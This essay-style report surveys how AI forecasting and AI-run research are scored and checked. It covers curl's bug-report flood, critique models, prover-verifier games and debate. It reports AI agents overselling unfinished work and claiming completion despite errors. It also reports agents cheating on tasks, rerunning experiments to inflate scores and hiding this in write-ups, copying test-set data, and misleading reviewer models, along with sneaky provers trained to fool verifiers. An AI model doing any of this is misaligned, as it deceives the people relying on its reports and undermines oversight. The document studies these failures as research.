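Search engines are an obvious source of leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions and found later information was pervasive and substantially inflated the measured accuracy. Pages change without getting a new date. Even an old page's ranking can reveal later information, because today's search engine ranks it. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently.

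*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that current models have memorized past economic outcomes that they are supposed to forecast from the documents of the time. Developers therefore use events from after the model's release, but a model that sees a question twice in training can still repeat a memorized answer the second time. To prevent this, Turtel and colleagues showed each question only once, in order of date.

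Knowing that a question has already resolved can reveal its answer. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question resolved before then, the answer must be no.

Chandak and colleagues measured how training is affected when answers leak into the questions. They had a model write questions from news articles, and over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training a forecasting model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse, but training with the same settings after they removed the leaks made it better. The likely reason is that the first model learned to look for the answer in the question, though they didn't test this directly. If so, this is a clear case of training rewarding a shortcut, and of forecasting improving once the shortcut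 was removed.

Asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids most of these leaks. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents this way over eight consecutive days, with real outcomes as the reward, and their accuracy generally improved. But in an eight-day run, agents can learn only from questions that resolve within that time.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Developers can't reward a forecast about 2060 based on the outcome until 2060. To train on such questions now, they have to go back to judging the argument, or check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, which is only a partial substitute.

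A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. "If the central bank cuts rates in March, will unemployment be below 5% in December?" has no answer if the bank doesn't cut. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets have to refund the bets in such cases. If conditions come true one time in ten, it takes 840 conditional forecasts to get 84 that can be scored. The forecasts that matter most may never be scored. If a government drops a plan because of a forecast that it would end in disaster, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

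Questions about rare events do resolve, but the outcomes provide very little evidence about who forecasts well. Suppose the true probability is 1%, and an honest forecaster says 1% while a complacent one says 0.1%. By the same calculation as before, it takes nearly 2,000 independent questions for the gap between their scores to reach two standard errors. In a hundred questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the complacent forecaster scores better.

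Even with plenty of data, an average Brier score gives little weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but only gives the base rate for the others scores 0.125, where lower is better. One who only gives the base rate for the rare events but improves the Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10. Training on this average would favour the second forecaster, even if the rare events were wars and pandemics.

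### Does the skill carry over?

The usual reply is that a model doesn't need rewards for distant forecasts, because forecasting next month and forecasting the next decade draw on many of the same skills, such as finding base rates and admitting uncertainty. Some evidence supports this over short periods. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates per event, rather than one, helped most for forecasts more than 14 days ahead (a benefit of 0.072) and least for those within three days (0.017). Chandak and colleagues found that their training also improved calibration on general knowledge and science questions and made answers about events up to 2028 more consistent. However, consistent forecasts can all be wrong.

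Other results suggest the skill is narrower. In the same study, training only on questions whose answer is a name didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Training in date order may not help with long-range forecasts either. Paleka and colleagues argue that a model which has just learned about last week's events is only practising short-range ones.

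Forecasters with excellent records have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one. A single event that was given a 5% chance proves little, but Alexander says the forecasters have erred in the same direction every year.

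Researchers may be able to get the missing outcomes, at least for conditional forecasts. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that lets them reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. They can then score forecasts about both choices, which nobody can do for a real central bank's decision.

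## Research and other long tasks carried out by AI agents

A forecast comes true or not regardless of what the forecaster writes, but research often has no such independent outcome. An agent (a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reading files) may spend days on a project and then write the report on it, which may be all that anybody reads.

### Why faking gets cheaper as the work gets longer

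Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean a dataset, run six experiments on it and write up the results, which would take a skilled person 40 hours. Five experiments go well, but the sixth keeps failing, and fixing it would take ten of those hours. The agent can instead describe the five in detail and, with no effort, leave out the sixth. The report would look thorough to someone who read it for 20 minutes. They would have to compare it with the instructions point by point to notice the gap, and open the code and rerun it to find out whether the agent did the other five properly.

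In a long project, one difficult part can take a quarter of the effort but fill only one line of the summary. An agent can therefore save a lot of work by skipping only the hard parts, with little risk of being caught. This doesn't work for matrix multiplication, where any shortcut that saves much work is almost sure to fail Freivalds' test.

Seeming correct gets easier relative to being correct when nothing tests the finished work as a whole, because the grader then has to rely on samples and on the agent's own account. This is the normal situation in research. A task's length doesn't have this effect by itself. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean worked for eleven days, but a single missing lemma would have made the final check fail.

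### Greenblatt's account

Ryan Greenblatt described how this looks in practice in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). It is an expert's account of working with AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He had no fixed set of tasks and no comparison group, and he says he is often guessing at causes. He also uses models in an unusual way, giving them very difficult jobs and letting groups of agents run unsupervised for a long time. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary software to see much less of what he describes.

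Greenblatt reports that agents oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult, or hard to check with a program. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to rebuild some code so that it could be interrupted at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but it didn't make the program use them, didn't add any of the interruptions, and didn't test anything. The existing tests passed because the old code was still running. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

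In one simpler case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines, the script printed errors, and the agent reported that the task was done. In another, an agent built a dataset of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but put the answer to an intermediate step in the question. It displayed a tidy sample without comment when asked to show some of the data, but named the flaw at once when asked whether it noticed any issues.

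Greenblatt also saw outright cheating, and on some kinds of task Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Cheating was most common on very hard tasks without a clean automatic grade, especially when the cheat resembled a legitimate practice. For example, someone developing a cyberattack may reasonably simulate one part while working on another, but some agents presented a mostly simulated attack as a complete success.

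Having a second model review the work helped, but the first model's write-up often misled the reviewer, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Reviewers' ratings could also be a surprisingly poor guide to progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated had achieved less but looked better. Running the same task several times and keeping the version with the best review therefore favours runs with cheating.

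Greenblatt calls the pattern *apparent-success-seeking*. He thinks it comes from a jumble of habits that worked well in training, not from sabotage or the pursuit of one clear goal. He hadn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, though one of his examples comes close. His program let an agent stop only after it declared that it had gone through a checklist, and agents sometimes declared this falsely.

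Greenblatt thinks the graders used in training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded this behaviour. Agents typically skipped the parts where they were likely to fail visibly and where a program couldn't easily check the result. If a grader takes points off for a visible failure but misses a gap, skipping a part without saying so scores higher than trying and failing. This explanation fits the theory of accepted errors well, but Greenblatt inferred it from how finished models behave, without access to the training.

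### How this compares with the developer's reports

With each model, Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. Greenblatt says that the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would lead readers to expect very well-behaved models. The card for a later model, Mythos Preview, called it "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". Greenblatt had not used Mythos Preview, but guessed from the published evidence that it was somewhat but not hugely better.

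He gives several reasons for the difference between these reports and his impressions. His use of the models is unusual, Anthropic may have tuned its models to the measures it reports, and it has a commercial interest in a favourable picture. He also doubts that the comparisons between models are fair, because agents misbehave most on tasks at the limit of what they can do, and that limit differs between models. A new model may fake less on last year's tasks simply because it can now do them, while still faking as much as earlier models did on tasks at its own limit.

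If so, Anthropic and Greenblatt could both be right. Comparing models on impossible tasks avoids this problem, because greater skill can't make honest work on them any easier. Greenblatt points out that Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of such tasks despite clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. This suggests that at least some of the improvement on ordinary tasks came from skill.

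### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave agents a hard research problem with a known solution. The solution was SDPO, a technique recently published by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper. Epoch AI gave each of them 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and asked for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.

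Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the gain from SDPO. But it made training much slower, and Epoch AI excluded part of the gain as outside the task. In a fair comparison with equal training times, Sol's method achieved 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve on the existing one.

The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, and with enough reruns a useless method can look good by chance. Suppose a method does nothing, but its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. If a report gives only that best score, the number is accurate, but readers can't see the problem unless they know about the other nine runs. Fable 5's write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol's didn't mention them.

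Both write-ups also described the new methods at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye found that the models showed more awareness in their private reasoning than in their reports. Both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". (A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.) Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but leave open how far it was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

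In this case, seeming correct was clearly much easier than being correct. Neither model could make a real advance, but producing an apparent one took only some spare computing time. Epoch AI noticed because its researchers read the transcripts, checked each result and already knew what a good solution looked like. Someone who read only the write-ups would have seen two new methods reported as working.

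Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO, and didn't mention where its method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments, then presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. No model matched the original result, even one that had the text of the paper. So besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble carrying out one they already had. The experiment covers only one invention, though, and the models might do better on others.

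### Research graded by people who had answered the same question

Good graders are harder to find when nobody knows the answer to a research question. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to scientific conferences, where reviewers judge papers without knowing who wrote them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that this is a weak check. The machine learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Producing papers by machine also takes little effort, so a developer can submit many. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

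Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of unpublished papers that two groups of researchers had just submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and full internet access. The researchers then graded what the agents wrote. They had spent months on the same questions, so they were among the hardest readers to fool.

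The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tested a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and by how the agents handled hundreds of hours of computing, and both thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

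The agents gave those ideas up too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped all of them within fourteen hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper about why they had failed. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use. They also asked other models to review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over.

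Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no case of an agent inventing results, or hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a better story. Seven of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick. The agents started with ambitious claims and withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five errors.

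This is good evidence against the idea that agents fake their results whenever a task is too hard for them. It is less clear that the agents were doing their best. Some of the collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, because the set-up required a paper and a negative result is the easiest kind to write. Adding a caveat also takes far less work than redesigning an experiment. Greenblatt saw much the same thing when reviewers criticised his agents' work, and he had to tell agents insistently to fix problems rather than document them. The caveats satisfied nobody here, although they often satisfied the reviewer in Greenblatt's case.

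Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways but wrote down its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative finding. The same model inflated its results in Epoch AI's experiment, where it was given a number to beat. An agent can rerun an experiment until a number goes up by luck, but rerunning it doesn't make an argument more convincing. That may explain why the model behaved differently, but the two experiments differ in many other ways.

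The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Its core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and the team acknowledges that this could have influenced the design and interpretation. They released the reviews and the material for one of the two projects so that others can judge. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is larger and grades with rubrics. Ten scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to earlier research and wrote down what they would expect of a publishable answer. A rubric can be reused, but training on it carries the risks of rubric grading.

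### The same habit in a short task

One developer noticed apparent-success-seeking in a job that takes minutes. The developer's spam filter was a language model given instructions and a few labelled example messages. When the developer asked a coding assistant to add more examples, the assistant copied messages from the filter's test set. The filter's test score went up, but the filter may not have got any better at recognising spam.

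The developer proposed using the difference between two scorers' results to indicate how much of a model's success is only apparent. A gameable scorer evaluates what a user would normally check, such as the test score. A robust scorer evaluates how the model got that result, in this case whether the examples were really new. As a first try, the developer gave four models a version of the same job, 20 times each, and complained about copied examples after every attempt.

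| Model | Attempts that copied test messages | Copied and disclosed it | Copied again after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |

The test is too small to tell us much about any of these models in general. It covers one task, and even a model that copied 14% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of not copying in 20 attempts. Sonnet 5 also imitated the pattern of some test messages without copying them. The developer counted copied messages but didn't run the resulting filters on new ones, so the experiment doesn't yet measure the difference between apparent and real success. Still, with the same task and the same easy trick available, two of the four models used the trick often and the other two never did.

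GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 hadn't copied anything, but neither disputed the complaint that they had. This is a reason to be careful with models' confessions. When Greenblatt questioned an agent that had blamed non-existent time constraints, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He gives this admission little weight, and he is probably right, since models seem to accept criticism whether or not it is true.

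### How Greenblatt's predictions stand

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would become much rarer within a year, or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. Both estimates apply to tasks that are as hard for 2027 models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6, and about as hard to check. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. On tasks where experts often disagree and no program can help, he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist.

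The year doesn't end until April 2027, and nobody seems to have repeated his tasks with newer models. The evidence since then is mixed. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, Opus 4.8 still stopped early, once declaring a project complete seven hours before the deadline, but it openly reported that its own reviewer would reject the paper. In October, Epoch AI was still finding write-ups that oversold their results, including one by the much newer GPT-6 Astra. Overselling had therefore not disappeared from hard research tasks by then, but we can't tell whether it had become much rarer without a rate to compare.

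### Progress on tasks that are hard to score

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this figure is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks, or growing tenfold per year. The best public models now reach 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

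METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and found progress there too. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers rated. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. It also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so the bar can't have been very high. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

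Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's findings don't contradict this, because the gap can grow while performance on both improves. But they don't confirm it either, because one result is a length of time (27 hours) and the other is a quality rating ("borderline above the bar"), and there is no obvious way to measure the gap between them. The study by Kirgis and colleagues isn't independent support, since Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also worked on it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* is more cautious. It documents a speed-up that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

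By Wei's verifier's law, models should improve faster at code than at research even if nobody ever rewards a bad research paper, because the lack of a good grader slows learning. A large gap between the two therefore wouldn't show that models have learned to fake open-ended work. If Greenblatt is right about the origin of apparent-success-seeking, it comes from training with a bad grader.

### Three explanations

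One explanation for all these failures is that the models aren't good enough yet. This accounts well for the rejected papers, and for the models that couldn't match SDPO when given the paper. It also fits Epoch AI's tests on its own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models and four others still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

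Lack of skill can explain some of the overselling, because it takes judgement to see that your own work is poor. The reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues mostly gave "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. An agent that overrates its own work like this will oversell it sincerely. But lack of skill doesn't explain why the agent that saw a script fail reported success, or why the models that knew their reruns would inflate their scores left the reruns out of the report.

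The limit on how much text a model can take in at once, its *context window*, may be another part of the explanation. A long project fills the window, and software can then replace the earlier text with a summary that loses some of the instructions. Kirgis and colleagues think this is why agents broke rules they had acknowledged at the start, such as the limit on the paper's length. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before its window of 200,000 tokens was full. But Opus 4.6, which has a window of a million tokens, tended to start cutting corners at around 500,000 to 700,000, well before the window was full. A full window can also make an agent forget a step, but it doesn't explain why the agent's report marks that step as done.

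Greenblatt's explanation, that training rewarded the appearance of success, best accounts for why the agents' mistakes make their work look better than it is. Agents that were merely forgetful or unskilled should sometimes report finished work as unfinished, or worry about work that was fine, but Greenblatt virtually never saw an agent volunteer doubts about the quality of its own work. The same explanation can also account for part of what the context explanation covers. If training cut off any attempt that filled the context window and gave it no reward, it would have favored agents that stopped early.

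The theory has more trouble explaining the papers that Africa and Nguyen reviewed, which were so full of doubts that they were hard to read. One possible explanation is that those agents were writing for referees, who like caveats. The agent's own reviewer complained of a 40-line hedged passage "that argues with hypothetical reviewers". But if the theory predicts confidence for one reader and hedging for another, it needs an independent account of what each reader rewards. Otherwise it could be made to fit any result.

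Each explanation is probably partly right, but we can't learn how much each contributes by observing finished models. To find out, somebody would have to train two copies of a model on the same long tasks with different graders, as Helff and colleagues did with their puzzles about trains. Their experiment was practical because a program applied both graders. For a six-day research project, the strict grader would have to be a person like Africa or Nguyen, who would need to read thousands of papers.

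## What happens when checking or correct work gets cheaper

Such an experiment would take a lot of experts' time. But the effort required for honest work, faking and checking also changes outside the laboratory, and we can look at what people and models did when it changed.

### curl's security reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. From April 2019 to January 2026, people who reported a security flaw in curl could earn money for it. They received over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

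For the first few years, the team could spot and reject bad reports almost as easily as spam. Language models made the bad reports look better. In December 2023, someone reported a memory error in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg spent nineteen minutes reading the code three times without finding the error, then asked where it was. He got several more invented answers before he closed the report that afternoon. In a post about such cases, he wrote that the better a worthless report looks, the longer it takes to reject. More convincing fakes are therefore harder to catch and leave the team less time for real reports.

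By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's vulnerability reports to curl had turned out to be genuine, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, which comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work. When 15% of reports are genuine, the team has to read about seven to find one vulnerability, which takes 10 to 80 hours. At 5%, it has to read twenty, which takes 30 to 240 hours. Some members of the team had only three hours a week for curl.

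Sending a report could still be worthwhile. One with a 5% chance of success was worth about $57 on average, which is good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowers the reputation of people who send bad ones, but they can open a new account. Some people suggested charging a fee and returning it for proper reports. At a 5% chance of success, a fee of about $60 would have cancelled the average gain. Stenberg thought that a fee would be hostile to newcomers and that collecting it internationally would be too much work. He also thought many senders believed they were helping, and a fee wouldn't have made them better at telling real flaws from invented ones.

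The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. The number of reports fell substantially, though Stenberg thought the move might explain part of that. In March the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April worthless AI reports were no longer a problem. Again 15 or 16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, even though reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and almost all senders used AI.

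Better models can explain why the number of good reports grew so much, because they made real flaws easier to find. Ending the rewards should have meant fewer reports, because it removed the payment for finding a real flaw or inventing one without changing how hard either was. It could have raised the share of good reports, if people who wanted to help kept reporting and people who wanted money left, but it can't explain the growth in their number.

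Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for vulnerabilities in 2025 but saw no meaningful increase in reports, so rewards alone don't cause a surge in reports. In an informal poll in 2026, people from Ruby, Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend as curl, but the poll doesn't show which projects had changed their rewards. I think the models caused most of the improvement, but this case doesn't show whether the worthless reports would have stopped if curl had kept paying.

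### When most reports are useful

Although the reports had improved, they gave the team more work. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one report a day. During 2026, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs, so seven reports would typically contain one vulnerability, three bugs and three that were neither. A real vulnerability also takes more work than a false one, because somebody has to confirm it, fix it, find out when it entered the code and write a public warning. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on the reports, and his wife raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

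The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Its members said they felt relieved within days and went back to work they had neglected, and no emergency occurred. But the respite was short, and in October Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities at once. Since late October, people have had to report minor vulnerabilities in public. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to help judge these reports, although making them public also lets attackers see them sooner.

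Proposed changes to curl's code had not caused the same trouble by the time the rewards ended. About 200 automated checks run on each change, and nobody needs to look at it until it passes them. The comparison is useful because the project and the period are the same, but curl never paid for code changes, so people also had less incentive to send bad ones.

The closest thing to an automated check for a vulnerability is a *reproducer*, a small program that triggers the flaw. Stenberg asks reporters to include one. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new scanning service to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The report included everything needed to reproduce the attack, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours.

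A reproducer shows that a behavior occurs, but not how serious it is. In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last was wrong; following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports described real problems, but most exaggerated the danger. The team had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the team accepted one.

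Judging whether a problem matters can take far longer than fixing it. In December 2025 the team fixed a bug that affected only web addresses starting with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The reporter wanted it listed as a vulnerability and appealed to MITRE. On 24 June 2026, more than six months after the fix, MITRE decided that the bug wasn't a vulnerability.

### Donald Knuth's error reports

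The computer scientist Donald Knuth has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years. The first person to find an error in certain books traditionally gets a credit of $2.56 at a fictional bank (Newsroom America, *The Cat Anomaly #7*, 2026). In November 2026, Knuth announced that he would not look at any reports sent after the 25th until he had published an updated list of known errors for the book concerned (*Moratorium*, 2026). Readers with language models were sending reports faster than he could read them, and he insists on verifying everything himself.

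Knuth found from a random sample that the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors that others had already sent in. Such reports can be correct and still be of no use to him. An up-to-date list of reported errors would let readers spot a repeat before sending it, but making fakes harder to produce wouldn't help.

Knuth also asks for a kind of report that would be much easier to fake. In *Recent News*, he lists difficult exercises and asks readers to write in if they have checked one carefully and believe it is completely correct (Knuth, 2026). As with software flaws, it's much easier to confirm an error than to confirm that there is none, and a model could write hundreds of these messages without reading any of the exercises.

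### Critiques that help people find mistakes

A model can also make checking easier by pointing out what might be wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries, some of which contained a flaw planted by the writer. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with eight model-written critiques. They took about as long either way.

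People found more flaws with the model's help, and the help didn't make them noticeably more gullible. The researchers had the writers of the misleading summaries judge every criticism, and they considered 71% valid when the critics had help and 73% when they didn't. The average number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help, but people still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

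Saunders and colleagues distinguished between producing a good answer, recognising a bad one and explaining what is wrong with it. In one of their examples, a model summarised a story about "Minecraft Steve" as taking place in a medieval kingdom. A model might give that summary a low score without being able to explain that the story is set in a video game. The explanation matters because a person can check it against the story, but has to take the score on trust.

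To compare the last two skills, the researchers used each one to choose the better of two summaries. The first method used the model's own estimate of whether a summary was flawed. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary and people judged how serious the problem was. The model's estimates led to better choices, and this advantage showed no sign of shrinking in larger models. The models therefore seemed able to detect flaws that their critiques didn't explain.

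Larger models also wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, even when flawed, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. This is encouraging. However, Saunders and colleagues trained these models to imitate people's work, and they warn that the trend might disappear if models were trained with reinforcement learning to write both the answers and the critiques.

More recent evidence comes from a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, which provided AI reviews of papers alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which people rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but thought them somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. About half (49.4%) agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. The survey collected opinions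 and did not measure how many errors either kind of review caught.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several of their comments praise the AI for noticing that a paper contradicted itself. One paper said a device had "no passivation", meaning no protective layer, but also mentioned a protective coating, and only one AI reviewer questioned this. A reader can confirm such a contradiction by comparing two passages. Critiques probably help most with mistakes like these, which are hard to notice but easy to confirm, and less when the reader needs years of experience to tell whether the criticism is fair.

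### Training a model to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model without this aim, rewarding it only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems. It solved more problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

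The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Then they assigned the prover a helpful or sneaky role for each problem. In both roles it was rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the verifier learned from the latest misleading ones.

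This experiment directly measured how hard it is to fake an answer, which is rare. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers against the verifiers from each round and counted the training steps each prover needed to fool its verifier. The number generally grew from round to round. Larger verifiers were also harder to fool. Some sneaky provers could still fool a verifier a thousandth of their size until the fourth round, but after the initial round, none fooled a verifier a hundredth of their size within 8,000 steps. The researchers tried only a few kinds of attack, and others might have worked.

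A verifier can be too large or too small. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust, and the solutions were hard for people to read. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. A verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover also gave poor results, perhaps because it couldn't follow the mathematics.

The effects carried over to people, who became faster and more accurate over the rounds at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that their accuracy was about 60%, compared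 with about 80% after training on correctness alone. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, much as RLHF rewards a model for scoring well with a reward model. They let each round continue until fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct, then trained the verifier on the results. In later rounds, accuracy generally took longer to fall that far. This supports the idea that making a grader harder to fool delays the shift towards faking. They found no clear evidence that these solutions became easier for people to judge.

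Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by separating solving from explaining. They trained one model to get correct answers and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check, while keeping the same answer. On 1,024 test problems, the first model was right 57.0% of the time, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained to do both was right only 22.3% of the time. That comparison may be unfair because the single model couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

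Both studies used problems with known answers, so the researchers could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Developers need this method most for tasks without an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be clear about mathematics would also be clear about other subjects, but they didn't test this.

### Letting two models argue

The verifier in these games sees one solution at a time, while in a *debate*, two models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, who sees both arguments. If one model presents an argument with a thousand steps and the other points to a mistake in step 614, the judge has to check only that step. If debate works as hoped, the judge can tell which model is right even when it could never have found the answer itself.

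Kirchner and colleagues review experiments on debate, which have had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people didn't make judges with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better for human judges than hearing from a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that models trained only to be persuasive could help both human and model judges.

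These experiments mostly used questions about a story, and the debaters supported their answers with verified quotations from it. That rules out the invented quotations that fooled people in the RLHF experiment on passages. But the debaters' main advantage was access to the text. In research, experts' advantage is more often skill, and there may be no passage that settles the question.

Debate can also fail when nobody can find the mistake. Suppose one step of a 100-step argument is wrong, and even the model that wrote it doesn't know which. An honest opponent has good reason to think the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake either, and a judge's spot checks would probably miss it too. The opponent may well lose, and writing the argument took much less effort than refuting it would.

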